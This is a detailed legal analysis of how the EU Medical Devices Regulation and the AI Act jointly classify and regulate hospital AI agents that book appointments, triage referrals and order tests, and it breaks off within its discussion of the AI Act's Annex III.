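# How the EU AI Act and medical device law apply together to AI agents that schedule, triage and order tests

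## What a clinical agent does and which two EU laws apply to it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps and carries them out through other systems. In a hospital, those systems include the appointment book, the patient record and the laboratory's order queue. Two EU product-safety laws can apply to such agents, though the EU has no law written specifically for them. The Medical Devices Regulation, or MDR (Regulation (EU) 2017/745), covers products with a medical purpose, including software. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) covers AI in every sector and, short of a ban, puts its heaviest duties on systems classed as high-risk. A company that sells an agent to a hospital may have to comply with both laws, and the hospital has duties of its own once it starts using the agent.

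### From advice to action

Hospitals have long used software that scores patients' risk. A typical sepsis alert computes a risk from a patient's vital signs and shows it on a screen, and a nurse or doctor then decides what to do. An agent can act without waiting for that decision. It receives a goal, chooses a step towards it, calls other software to perform that step, reads the result and chooses the next one. By the time it finishes, it has, for example, ordered a laboratory test or changed a patient's appointment.

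*MedAgentBench* (2025) is a simulated record system for testing medical agents on 300 tasks, which two internal medicine physicians contributed from everyday inpatient and outpatient work. A clinician gives a high-level task to the orchestrator, the program that runs the agent. The agent interprets the task and plans function calls, which are structured requests to other software. It sends them to a server that uses FHIR, a common standard for exchanging health data, and they can modify the records database. The clinician gets a summary of what the agent did only after these steps. Unless the hospital requires approval before the change, a clinician who relies on the summary will learn of a wrong order only after the laboratory has received it.

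*Legal implications of agentic AI in healthcare*, an overview by the law firm Freshfields, describes agents as systems that make autonomous decisions and perform tasks with some independence, often with minimal human oversight. The AI Act has no separate category for agents. It defines an AI system as any machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. This definition covers both a machine-learned sepsis score and an agent. The term "Agentic AI" now appears in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It is part of a catch-all entry for emerging technologies in a list of codes for the kinds of AI a certification body may assess, and the list does not define it.

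The working example here is a hospital agent that a manufacturer has built on a general-purpose language model, which is trained for many kinds of text work rather than for medicine in particular. The hospital gives the agent write access to the patient record. It books and moves appointments, ranks incoming patients and referrals by urgency, and orders laboratory tests and imaging. When a family doctor refers a man with weight loss and anaemia, the agent ranks the referral as urgent, orders blood tests and a scan, and moves another patient's routine check-up to free a slot.

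The three functions carry different risks, and one model's error can affect all of them. A wrong booking usually means a wasted journey for the patient. But this booking followed from the ranking, and if the agent had ranked the letter as routine, the scheduling function would have put a patient with possible cancer at the back of the queue. An unnecessary scan exposes the patient to radiation.

### What is already in use

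The closest equivalent to this agent in routine care is probably Smart Triage, which the company Rapid Health sells to general practices in England. According to NHS Innovation Accelerator's *Smart Triage*, the patient enters symptoms online, by phone or at the desk, and the software asks structured questions. It then assigns one of five urgency levels, from black for an emergency to green for routine, and offers appointments with a doctor, nurse or other professional, without staff or clinicians having to step in. More than one million patients can book this way through the national health app, according to NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App*. In practices that already used the product, the average wait for an appointment fell from 11 days to 3. The published figures cover waits, phone calls and satisfaction, but not how often the software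 ranked a patient wrongly.

Smart Triage is "fully autonomous", the accelerator's phrase, in that nobody checks each patient's ranking, but the software has little freedom in how it reaches one. According to Rapid Health's *Service Definition* (2026), the company defines and maintains the clinical logic, and the automation runs within it. In the terms used above, Smart Triage acts on other systems but does little planning.

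Its legal status is changing too. An older Rapid Health page, *Better manage patient demand with smarter triage in primary care*, listed it as a class I device, the lowest risk class, under the UKCA marking (the British counterpart of the EU's CE marking). That fits the British guidance in *Appendix 1 symptom checkers*, which puts such software in class I unless it allows direct diagnosis. In *Smart Triage*, its current listing on the British government's procurement site, Rapid Health reports that its quality management system is undergoing certification as part of a conformity assessment for CE class IIb. The MDR has four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III), so this would move the product up two. Much of the difference comes from Rule 11, the MDR's software classification rule.

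The Spanish company Tucuvi runs a voice agent called LOLA that telephones patients and hands over to staff when required. Pulse 2.0's *Tucuvi* lists more than 50 workflows on the company's platform, including follow-up after surgery, medication management and scheduling. The Barcelona hospital Vall d'Hebron adopted LOLA to follow heart-failure patients through autonomous calls, hoping to keep in closer touch with all of them while its staff concentrate on those who need the most attention. Tucuvi says the technology makes minor clinical decisions during the call, according to Tech.eu's *Clinical voice AI startup Tucuvi raises $20M* (2026). Cathay Innovation's *Tucuvi Raises $20M Series A*, an investor's copy of the press release, describes LOLA as following clinically validated protocols and certified as class IIb software. Infermedica announced the same class for its triage, intake and follow-up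 platform in *Not all AI is created equal. We've got MDR Class IIb certification* (2025).

MIRA, the best-documented agent that orders tests on its own, has done so only in simulation. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) summarises a study in *Nature* in which researchers rebuilt more than 500 real past cases in a simulated emergency department. Virtual patients answered questions using their documented histories. MIRA had eleven tools and over 85,000 possible actions, including laboratory tests, imaging, prescriptions and admission decisions, and it made more accurate diagnoses than the physicians who worked through the same cases. It is a research system, so it has no regulatory status. Jakob Kather, who led the work, compares such agents to an aircraft's autopilot and holds that ultimate responsibility stays with physicians.

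An agent that diagnoses well may still order the wrong tests. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) compared a new system, Decision2Care, with MIRA-v2 running on three different language models, across 546 cases. Decision2Care requested 49.7% of the blood tests that the patients' doctors had ordered, while the MIRA-v2 versions requested 35.7% to 43.9%. Decision2Care's share ranged from 16.6% in appendicitis to 79.7% in pneumonia.

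The same comparison scored each system's distance from the record, where 0 means identical orders and an extra test counts twice as much as a missed one. If the record holds ten tests and the agent requests five of them plus five others, the distance is 1 − 5/(5 + 10 + 5), or 0.75. Decision2Care averaged 0.713 and the others between 0.580 and 0.641, which suggests that it found more of the recorded tests partly by ordering many more. The record is an imperfect standard because doctors also order unnecessary tests. Still, an extra test matters more when the agent orders it than when software only suggests it, because a doctor can ignore a suggestion but an order leads to a blood draw.

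Hospitals are approaching clinical agents with some caution. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London started a programme in November 2026 on how to bring agents safely into its workflows (ICT&health, *NHS hospital explores the future of agentic AI*, 2026). The English health service also plans to offer AI triage in its national app to 200,000 people in the first year, but *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026) reported that health leaders question the evidence behind it. The products in daily use mostly act alone but follow protocols their makers fixed beforehand, while the agents that plan freely work on simulated patients. The example agent combines the two, with its general-purpose model and write access, and neither EU law was written with quite that kind of product in mind.

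### How EU product law works

No EU agency approves medical devices the way regulators approve medicines, although press releases about these products often refer to "European regulatory approval". Under both the MDR and the AI Act, as is usual in EU product safety law, the manufacturer must show that its product meets the law.

A product's legal classification depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions and in sales material. A program that fills empty clinic slots and one that sorts patients by symptoms might share most of their code and still be classified differently. Careful wording in the small print gives a manufacturer only limited protection, because advertising counts too. Healthcare in Europe's *AI triage to cut NHS waiting lists by 70%* describes Sword Intelligence, which supports a national AI "front door" to care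 in Greece, as automating "non-clinical workflows", including triage. Whether triage can be non-clinical depends on what the software does with the patient's information, however it is labelled.

The law then sets requirements for the product, mostly in general terms. For example, the manufacturer must reduce risks as far as possible, but the law does not specify how. European technical standards provide the detail. A manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally referenced for this purpose, is legally presumed to comply.

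The manufacturer next carries out a conformity assessment to show that the product meets those requirements. It compiles technical documentation and runs a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product. For most class I devices, the manufacturer does the assessment alone. From class IIa upwards, it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to examine manufacturers and their products. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE marking on the product and may sell it in every member state.

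After the sale, national authorities carry out market surveillance and can demand the documentation, order corrections and take an unsafe product off the market. The manufacturer has to keep monitoring its product's performance and report serious incidents.

This pattern suits a product whose function its maker can describe in advance, but it fits a language model less well. The model inside the example agent could draft a discharge letter or suggest a drug dose if asked, and the manufacturer may have evidence for neither. The intended purpose defines what the manufacturer has to prove, but it does not by itself stop the agent from doing something else, so the manufacturer has to build that limit into the agent's tools and permissions.

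### What each law protects

The MDR requires a device to be safe and to perform clinically as its manufacturer claims. For the urgency ranking, the manufacturer would need clinical evidence that the agent recognises urgent patients in the population it is meant for, and that the benefit outweighs the harm from missing some of them.

The AI Act also protects health and safety, and adds fundamental rights such as freedom from discrimination. The amending regulation lists the dangers that the Act's high-risk rules address: bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. The main guidance on combining the two laws is a joint FAQ from the Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of member-state representatives, and the Artificial Intelligence Board, its counterpart for the AI Act (MDCG, 2025). The two groups point out that the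 MDR covers software risks but does not explicitly address those specific to AI, and conclude that the laws apply simultaneously and complement each other. Their reading is not legally binding, as only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

In practice the two laws overlap considerably. If the agent ranks referrals lower when the letter is in clumsy Dutch, that is a flaw in clinical performance under the MDR, because the evidence has to represent the patients on whom the hospital will use the device. Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, the manufacturer must also examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. This duty can matter even where the MDR requirement hardly would, for example if patients with foreign names kept getting the least convenient appointments but nobody's health suffered.

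### Who answers for what

For medical devices, MDCG treats the MDR's "manufacturer" and the AI Act's "provider" as equivalent terms for whoever makes the agent and puts it on the market. A different company usually supplies the language model and has separate duties under the AI Act, but the agent's manufacturer remains responsible for the finished product.

The other two terms, user and deployer, are easy to confuse. Under the MDR, a user is any healthcare professional or lay person who uses a device. Under the AI Act, a deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The hospital that runs the example agent is therefore its deployer, and the nurse who works with its rankings is a user. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) makes the same point about healthcare organisations. A doctor who runs a single-handed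 practice can be both. With Smart Triage, the patient typing in symptoms at home is also a user, while the practice is the deployer.

Rapid Health does not let the practices that buy its product change the clinical logic, but they can set the rules that act on its output, such as which appointment type or pool of slots an urgency level leads to. These rules are mostly administrative, but if a practice maps "next day" to a pool with no free slots tomorrow, patients ranked "next day" cannot get an appointment in time, even though their ranking is unchanged.

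The line between using an agent and making one is harder to draw when the agent is built on a language model, because a hospital may be able to change the agent's clinical behaviour by rewriting a few sentences of its instructions. Under the AI Act, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, or if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. A hospital that builds its own agent is its maker from the start, though the MDR has separate rules for devices that hospitals make and use in-house.

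Annex I of the AI Act sorts EU product laws into two lists, which determine how directly the Act applies to a product. High-risk products under the laws in Section A must meet the Act's high-risk rules directly, while those under Section B meet them mostly through their own sector's law. In July 2026 the European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B but left the MDR in Section A, so medical devices remain under both the MDR and the AI Act.

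## Deciding whether each function is a medical device, and in which risk class

The MDR applies only to the functions of the example agent that count as medical devices. The manufacturer has to decide whether each function counts as one, a step regulators call qualification, and then determine the risk class of each one that does. A hospital that builds its own agent starts with the same two questions, but different rules apply to it afterwards.

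### The test for a medical device

Under the MDR, a medical device is any article, including software, that its manufacturer intends for a specific medical purpose in human beings, such as the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis or treatment of disease. For software, manufacturers and authorities mostly work from MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (MDCG 2019-11), published in October 2019 and revised in June 2025. According to Sideri's *Revised guidance on classification of Medical Device Software in the EU* (2025), the revision expanded the guidance on modules and added examples but left the core principles unchanged. Like the joint FAQ, the MDCG guidance does not bind courts.

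The guidance breaks the definition into five steps:

1. Is the product software, meaning instructions that process input data and create output data? An agent is.
2. Is it an accessory to a medical device, or does it merely drive a piece of medical hardware? If so, the rules for accessories or for that hardware apply. Writing to an appointment book or an order queue does neither.
3. Does it do more with data than store, archive, transmit, losslessly compress or simply search it?
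4. Does it do this for the benefit of individual patients? Software that only aggregates population data drops out here.
5. Does it serve one of the medical purposes in the MDR's definition?

An agent built on a language model will nearly always pass step 3. MDCG does not count a natural-language search as "simple search" if it contributes to a medical purpose, so an agent that searches a patient's record for signs of urgency is doing more than simple search. The agent's functions get different answers at step 5.

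According to the MDCG, the risk of harm, even from a malfunction, is not a criterion for deciding whether a product qualifies as a medical device. A booking system that loses appointments can delay a cancer diagnosis and still fall outside the MDR, while a fairly harmless app that turns symbols into speech for people with aphasia is a device.

### Snitem and products with several functions

The main judgment on software, *Snitem*, arose from a French rule requiring software that helps doctors prescribe drugs to go through national certification. Snitem, the medical technology industry's association, and Philips France challenged the rule, and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, asked the EU's Court of Justice whether such software was a medical device. The Court answered in its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), its first ruling on the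 question. *When Does Stand-Alone Software Qualify as a Medical Device*, by Minssen, Mimler and Mak, examines what the judgment means for newer devices.

According to Mondaq's *Classification Of Software As A Medical Device*, the ruling held that software can be a device if at least one function uses patient-specific data to help a physician prescribe or calculate a dose. The law firm Soulier Avocats adds that the software does not have to act directly in or on the body, and that if a product has several modules, only those that meet the definition fall under device law.

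The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had argued that the functions of Philips's program could not be separated and classified one by one, according to Arnold & Porter's *Advocate General Endorses MEDDEV Guidance on Classification of Software Programmes* (2017). The Court instead allowed functions to be classified separately, so a vendor cannot keep a clinical function outside medical device law by bundling it with administrative ones, and does not have to certify its billing screen just because the same product calculates doses.

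The case arose under the directive that preceded the MDR, but its reasoning should carry over because the MDR's definition is, if anything, wider. It adds prediction and prognosis to the list of purposes, and both fit triage well.

### Scheduling, triage and test ordering

Basic scheduling and test-ordering software is not a medical device. MDCG places hospital information systems that handle admissions, appointments and billing outside the MDR, along with laboratory systems that take test orders and sort samples. But it treats a module as a device if the module assesses how critical the requested tests are and automatically reprioritises the order from patient data. So software is a medical device when it works out the priority from the patient's data, rather than carrying out a priority set by someone else.

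A scheduling agent does administrative work when a nurse marks a referral as urgent and the agent finds the earliest slot. If the agent reads the referral letter and decides who goes first, it is doing triage, even if the software labels the function as scheduling. Predicting which patients will miss their appointments is probably administrative, because the forecast concerns attendance, not disease.

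Moving appointments can also involve clinical judgement, which is easier to overlook. When the example agent brought forward the appointment of the man with weight loss and anaemia, it postponed another patient's routine check-up. If it chose that patient because the booking was the most recent, it applied an administrative rule, but if it chose the patient whose condition could best wait, it made a second clinical judgement about someone whom nobody had asked it to assess.

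The triage function is almost certainly a medical device. The agent combines patient-specific data with an algorithm to predict that patient's need for care. This is close to how MDCG describes decision support software, which it consistently treats as a device.

Whether a test-ordering function is a medical device depends on who chooses the tests. When a doctor selects a standard set of blood tests for an operation and the agent sends the orders, the agent only transmits the doctor's choice. If the agent chooses the tests from the patient's symptoms, it influences the diagnosis. Snitem concerned prescribing, so applying it to tests is an inference, but it seems a safe one because diagnosis is the first purpose on the MDR's list.

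A function that uses laboratory data may fall under the EU's separate regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which covers tests on samples such as blood, instead of the MDR. That regulation applies if the software works only from laboratory results, for instance by adding a follow-up test whenever a value is out of range. If the software combines laboratory results with other data, MDCG asks which source substantially drives the result. For instance, MDCG says a deterioration score built on breathing rate, heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level stays under the MDR even if a hospital adds laboratory values. The example agent works mainly from letters, symptoms and case notes, so the MDR is more likely to apply to it.

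### Rule 11 and its thresholds

Under Rule 11, software that provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" is class IIa by default. It is class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration of someone's health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is also class IIa, or class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose variations could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software under the rule is class I.

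Very little medical device software falls in class I. MDCG takes the phrase about information for decisions to describe how practically all medical device software works, and its two class I examples are the symbol-to-speech app and an app that helps users conceive by tracking fertility. A triage or test-ordering function that counts as a medical device is almost certainly in class IIa or above.

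This brings in a notified body, because only class I manufacturers may certify their own software. The trade association COCIR's position paper *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) points out that the safety and performance requirements apply in every class. Outside checking increases with the class, because the law relies less on the manufacturer's own opinion of its product when a wrong output can do more harm. In higher classes, the notified body samples more of the technical documentation and the manufacturer reports more often, and class III normally requires a clinical investigation. A notified body's involvement also matters for whether the software counts as high-risk under the AI Act.

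MDCG applies the higher classes only where decisions based on incorrect information from the software are "reasonably likely" to have the impact that defines the class. This is narrower than a literal reading of "may cause" death, which would put a great deal of software in class III, since almost any clinical error can contribute to a death. In practice, the manufacturer has to identify the worst error that could credibly happen in normal use and work out how it would affect the patient.

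To help with classification, MDCG offers a grid adapted from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. The grid combines the patient's situation with how much the software's output influences the decision.

| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
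|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The grid is only an illustration, and it can come out lower than the words of the rule.

### The worst credible error in triage and test ordering

The most dangerous error a triage function can make is to rank a sick patient as able to wait. In an emergency department, a patient with sepsis could deteriorate in the waiting room. With referrals, the tumour of a man with weight loss and anaemia could grow for months while his letter sits in the routine pile. A false "routine" is an ordinary error for a triage function, because its job is to tell such patients apart from the others.

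Both situations are critical, and one of MDCG's examples describes cancer that way. Under the IMDRF definitions, which COCIR reproduces, triage counts as driving clinical management, so the grid gives class IIb. That matches the market, where LOLA and Infermedica's platform hold IIb certificates and Smart Triage is being assessed for the same class.

Class III is still arguable, because a patient wrongly sent to the back of the queue may die, and death is a class III criterion in Rule 11. MDCG also puts software that diagnoses acute stroke from images in class III, and a triage agent that writes "suspected stroke" beside its ranking is somewhat closer to that example. A manufacturer could instead limit the agent to serious but non-critical conditions and argue for class IIa. It would then have to show that critical patients stay out of the queue, which is difficult with skin complaints, for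 example, because some turn out to be melanoma.

An agent that orders tests can cause harm by ordering too few or too many. It might leave out the blood test for heart damage in a patient with chest pain, and a doctor who sees that the other results are normal might then send the patient home. Such omissions are plausible, since the best system in the simulated comparison described earlier requested only about half of the blood tests that the patients' doctors had ordered. An unneeded scan may turn up a harmless finding that leads to surgery, and surgery alone is enough to put the function in class IIb.

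The IMDRF's description of "driving clinical management" includes guiding the next diagnostic step, as ordering a test does. A hospital-wide ordering function is therefore likely to be class IIb, and the same argument for class III applies in borderline cases. A function that only repeats monitoring tests for stable patients with a chronic disease could plausibly stay in class IIa.

If several parts of the rule fit one device, the strictest applies. A manufacturer that sells a single agent for the whole hospital has to classify it by the sickest patients it will handle, no matter how many others have minor complaints.

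### Software that acts on its own conclusions

Rule 11 is about software that provides information for decisions, but the example agent makes the decision itself and carries it out. A manufacturer might therefore argue that the agent informs nobody and is "other software" in class I. That reading would put agents in a lower class when humans are less involved, which is very unlikely to be the rule's purpose.

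The wording does not force that result, because Rule 11 does not specify who takes the decision. MDCG's broad reading of the phrase removes most of the remaining doubt, and two of its examples already involve software that acts. The laboratory module automatically reprioritises orders, and the deterioration score is meant to trigger care processes. Both are medical devices under the ordinary rules.

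On 20 June 2024, the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg applied Rule 11 to a dermatology app, reversing a January 2024 ruling by the Regional Court that the app did not belong in class IIa or higher (Taylor Wessing, 2024). Patients chose a skin problem from a list, answered a matching questionnaire and sent photographs, and a dermatologist later replied with a diagnosis and treatment suggestions (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The app had a CE marking as class I (A&O Shearman, *Telemedicine software under scrutiny*). An opponent had applied for an interim order to keep it off the market until it was certified in class IIa or higher (CMS, *OLG Hamburg zum Inverkehrbringen medizinischer Software*).

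The ruling drew a lot of criticism. OpenRegulatory complained that neither the court nor the defendant had mentioned MDCG 2019-11, and that the court had misunderstood who provides the information in such an app. The digital health association Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung objected in *OLG Hamburg Entscheidung über asynchrone Telemedizin birgt Herausforderungen für die Digitalisierung* (2024) that the decision covers software that collects no data of its own and only forwards patients' data in a structured form. CMS argues in *Digital health apps and telemedicine in Germany* that reading the rule this broadly risks emptying class I.

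The critics may well be right about an app that forwards photographs, but their objection does not help the maker of the example agent, because the agent produces the urgency level itself. If passing on a questionnaire counts as providing information, ranking the patient who filled it in by urgency certainly does. The judgment came in interim proceedings, and courts elsewhere need not follow it.

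The MDR does distinguish between advising and acting in one place, Rule 22, which puts therapeutic devices in class III if they have a built-in diagnostic function that significantly determines how the device manages the patient. In MDCG's example, cognitive therapy software is in class III if it adapts the treatment of depression to its own diagnostic feedback, but in class IIa if a specialist chooses the therapy after seeing the software's result. Booking, ranking and ordering tests are not therapy, so Rule 22 does not cover them. It would become relevant if the manufacturer gave the agent a tool for prescribing, as the researchers did with MIRA.

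It is unclear whether acting without a clinician raises an agent's class under Rule 11. Under the IMDRF's definition, information that only informs clinical management does not trigger an immediate or near-term action. An agent that places the order itself can hardly meet that definition, so it does not fit in the lowest column of the grid. An assessor could go further and put it in the column for treating or diagnosing, because no clinician reviews its conclusion before it affects the patient's care. For critical conditions, this would mean class III. None of MDCG's classification examples settles the question, so a manufacturer planning an unsupervised agent would benefit from raising it with a notified body before designing its clinical study.

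### Keeping the functions apart

Snitem gives manufacturers a reason to split the agent into modules, so that booking falls outside the MDR and each clinical function gets its own class. MDCG allows this if the manufacturer clearly defines the boundaries and interfaces, tells users which parts carry a CE marking, and shows that the whole configuration is safe. Each module that is a device must meet the requirements on its own. A non-medical function that the device needs to work stays within the assessment, and scheduling is one of the examples MDCG gives.

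Whether triage needs the booking function depends on what the manufacturer claims for the product. If the triage module passes an urgency level to the hospital's existing appointment system, and staff could also book by hand, the device works without the booking function. If the manufacturer promises that urgent patients will get a slot within two weeks, it must also prove that booking works.

A language model makes it harder to separate an agent's functions into modules. In the example agent, one model reads the letter, ranks the patient, picks the slot and drafts the order in a single chain of steps, and a sentence added to its booking instructions could change how it ranks patients. Calling these steps modules would be hard to defend. A more convincing design would have a triage component that outputs one of a few fixed urgency levels, a booking component that receives this level without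 any of the clinical text, and an ordering component with its own intended purpose and list of permitted tests. The manufacturer would lose some of the flexibility that made an agent appealing.

If a device module runs through another program's interface, such as the hospital's record system, MDCG expects the manufacturer to assess that interface as part of usability and clinical performance, even when the other program is not a device. Staff can miss an accurate urgent flag if it appears in a tab they don't open.

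### How the Commission would rewrite Rule 11

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Rule 11 as part of a wider reform of the MDR. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists software among the products that would move to lower risk classes. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* reports that an evaluation of the existing law had found "unnecessary up-classification" of some software. A Commission official said the aim was to align software classes better with clinical risk (RAPS, the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society).

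The new rule would start from class I and list exceptions:

- Class III: the output is for a critical situation with a risk of causing death or irreversible deterioration.
- Class IIb: the output is for a serious situation with a risk of serious deterioration or surgery, or it drives clinical management in a critical one.
- Class IIa: the output is for a non-serious situation, or it drives management in a serious one, or it informs management in a critical or serious one.

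Lawyers and industry disagree about the effect this would have. In *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, Gleiss Lutz expects class I to become the general rule, which would be a fundamental change. COCIR argues that class I would in effect disappear, because non-serious situations fall into class IIa and the strictest matching exception applies.

Both readings are understandable. The exceptions follow the IMDRF grid closely, but the ambiguity seems to arise because the text doesn't limit its opening clauses to software that treats or diagnoses. With that limit, software that only drives or informs management in non-serious situations would remain in class I, and triage in critical situations would be IIb. As drafted, that triage function also matches the class III exception, and the strictest matching exception applies.

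COCIR would drop the distinction between driving and informing, partly because manufacturers could choose whichever word gives them the lower class. Under its alternative, the class would depend on whether a healthcare professional oversees the output. The table applies the current rule and both proposals to the agent.

| Function | Rule 11 today | Commission's proposal | COCIR, with professional oversight | COCIR, without it |
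|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking by an urgency level that staff set | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |
| Triage or choice of tests, critical conditions | IIb, arguably III | IIb, or III if read literally | IIa | III |
| Triage or choice of tests, serious conditions | IIa, arguably IIb | IIa, or IIb if read literally | IIa | IIb |
| Triage or choice of tests, non-serious conditions only | IIa | I, or IIa if read literally | I | I |

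Scheduling that sorts patients by clinical urgency belongs in the triage rows. For a hospital agent, the Commission's text changes very little, because hospitals rarely have a queue without serious cases in it. COCIR's version would matter more, because the class would depend directly on whether the agent acts alone. A manufacturer could bring an emergency triage agent down from class III to IIa by adding a clinician's review. COCIR represents manufacturers, who gain from lower classes, but it accepts that the review has to be clinically meaningful. Unless somebody tests whether staff read what they are confirming, manufacturers could get the lower class by adding a confirm button that staff press without reading.

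The reform is not yet law, and the current Rule 11 applies until Parliament and the member states agree on a final text. The European Parliament's health committee has adopted its position (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*), which largely keeps the Commission's proposal, with some changes (RAPS, *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*).

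### How misclassification happens and shows

An agent probably most often becomes a medical device unintentionally because its stated intended purpose is narrower than its marketing claims. For example, the manual might call it a workflow tool for administrative staff, while the brochure promises that it will find the urgent patients first. Advertising counts towards the intended purpose, so the brochure can make the product a device. MDCG adds that clinical evidence must support every medical claim, and the manufacturer may never have tested the function it advertises.

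Staff can also start using an agent in ways its documents don't cover. Suppose a hospital buys an agent only for booking, but the model inside it can read referral letters. Sooner or later, a clerk under pressure will ask it which patients can wait, and it will give a plausible answer. That question does not reclassify the product, because classification depends on the purpose the manufacturer intends. If the manufacturer learns of this use and starts to promote it, however, it has changed the intended purpose. An update that adds a clinical function can also change the intended purpose, and MDCG expects the manufacturer to reconsider both status and class when the software changes.

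Some products are in a low class because they were classified under the rules before the MDR. Most medical apps in Germany were class I under those rules, according to CMS. Older products can stay on the market during a transition that ends in December 2027 or December 2028, depending on their class. A triage tool's class I label may therefore be lawful for now but a poor guide to its class under Rule 11.

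A hospital can check much of this before it signs a contract. Software in class IIa or above carries its notified body's four-digit number beside the CE marking, so the supplier should explain why a triage product has none. The hospital can also compare the brochure with the stated intended purpose and ask which data each function reads. A booking function that needs laboratory results is probably doing more than booking. Another warning sign is a manual that requires a clinician to review every output when the software has no step for that review.

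If the buyer misses the problem, a competitor may notice it. The Hamburg case grew out of competition between two teledermatology companies, OnlineDoctor and Dermanostic, and DocCheck suspected that device law was being used against an unwelcome competitor. Medtech Insight's *Modified Dermatology App Now Escapes Ban As German Court Cases Continue* reports that a modified version of the app later escaped the ban.

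## Deciding whether the AI Act treats the agent as high-risk

Article 6 of the AI Act sets out two routes by which a system can be high-risk. The product route, in Article 6(1), covers AI that is a product under one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The listed-use route, in Article 6(2), covers AI whose intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, policing and access to public services. An agent can be high-risk by one route or both. The route affects when the rules start to apply and whether a patient can demand an explanation.

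The most complete interpretation of Article 6 is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which appeared on 19 May, more than three months late. The Commission's page for the guidelines has three draft documents and no final text. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) expected adoption by the end of 2026, but according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, there is no formal timetable. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, but national authorities will probably still use them to classify products.

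### An agent that is itself the device

The European Commission treats an AI system as a product in its own right if a company sells it independently, it has its own intended purpose, and one of the Annex I laws regulates it directly. A triage or test-ordering agent that meets the MDR's definition of a device meets all three conditions. Both functions are almost certainly in class IIa or above, so a notified body has to assess them. That requirement meets the last condition of the product route, so the agent is high-risk whether or not Annex III covers it.

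The AI Act relies here on the MDR's risk classification instead of its own, so a change of device class can move a product in or out of the high-risk category. If the Commission's proposed Rule 11 put triage of minor complaints in class I, that software would no longer need a notified body and so would no longer be high-risk through the product route.

Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) takes a stricter view and suggests that self-certification cannot keep even class I software out of the high-risk category. This seems to go further than the Commission's draft. The Commission was closing a loophole in laws such as the one on toys, where a manufacturer can avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. Under the draft, such a toy stays high-risk whichever procedure its manufacturer picks. The MDR gives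 manufacturers of class I software no such choice, because it doesn't require a notified body for that software.

### What the new definition of "safety component" changes

In July 2026 the European Union narrowed the term "safety component", after complaints that it swept in too much harmless AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the full text. The amended Article 3(14) still covers a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property, but a safety function now has to be the component's intended purpose: preventing or mitigating risks to health, safety or property. Three new paragraphs in Article 6 add detail:

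- Paragraph 1a excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- Paragraph 1b brings such AI back in if its failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety.
- Paragraph 1c takes a product out of the product route if it needs outside assessment solely for other risks, such as radio interference.

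Paragraph 1a does not change the classification of an agent that is itself a medical device, even if the vendor describes it in that paragraph's terms, such as "service efficiency" and "automation". Article 6(1) covers AI that is a safety component *or* is itself the product, and the amendment narrows only the first of these. Paragraph 1c does not change the classification either, because a notified body examines a medical device for risks to health and safety.

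The change matters more for AI inside a larger device. For example, triage software might run on fixed clinical rules and use a language model for a single step. If the model turns the patient's words into a list of symptoms, it is a safety component under paragraph 1b, because leaving out "chest pain" would send the patient to the back of the queue. If the model only makes the appointment confirmation friendlier, paragraph 1a probably applies.

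The European Commission's draft, written before the amendment, makes much the same distinction. In one example, AI that tunes the combustion in a gas appliance to save energy is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only plans heating times around a household's habits is not, because a fault means a cold room or a higher bill. The danger must be more than theoretical. Under the draft, failure includes false negatives, delays, loss of availability and gradual drift, all of which can happen to a clinical model.

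### Emergency triage in Annex III

Point 5(d) of Annex III lists AI that evaluates emergency calls or sets priorities in dispatching police, firefighters and medical aid, "as well as of emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Read strictly, this clumsy last phrase covers software that dispatches triage systems, but triage systems are not dispatched. The draft repeats the problem in its list of what the point includes.

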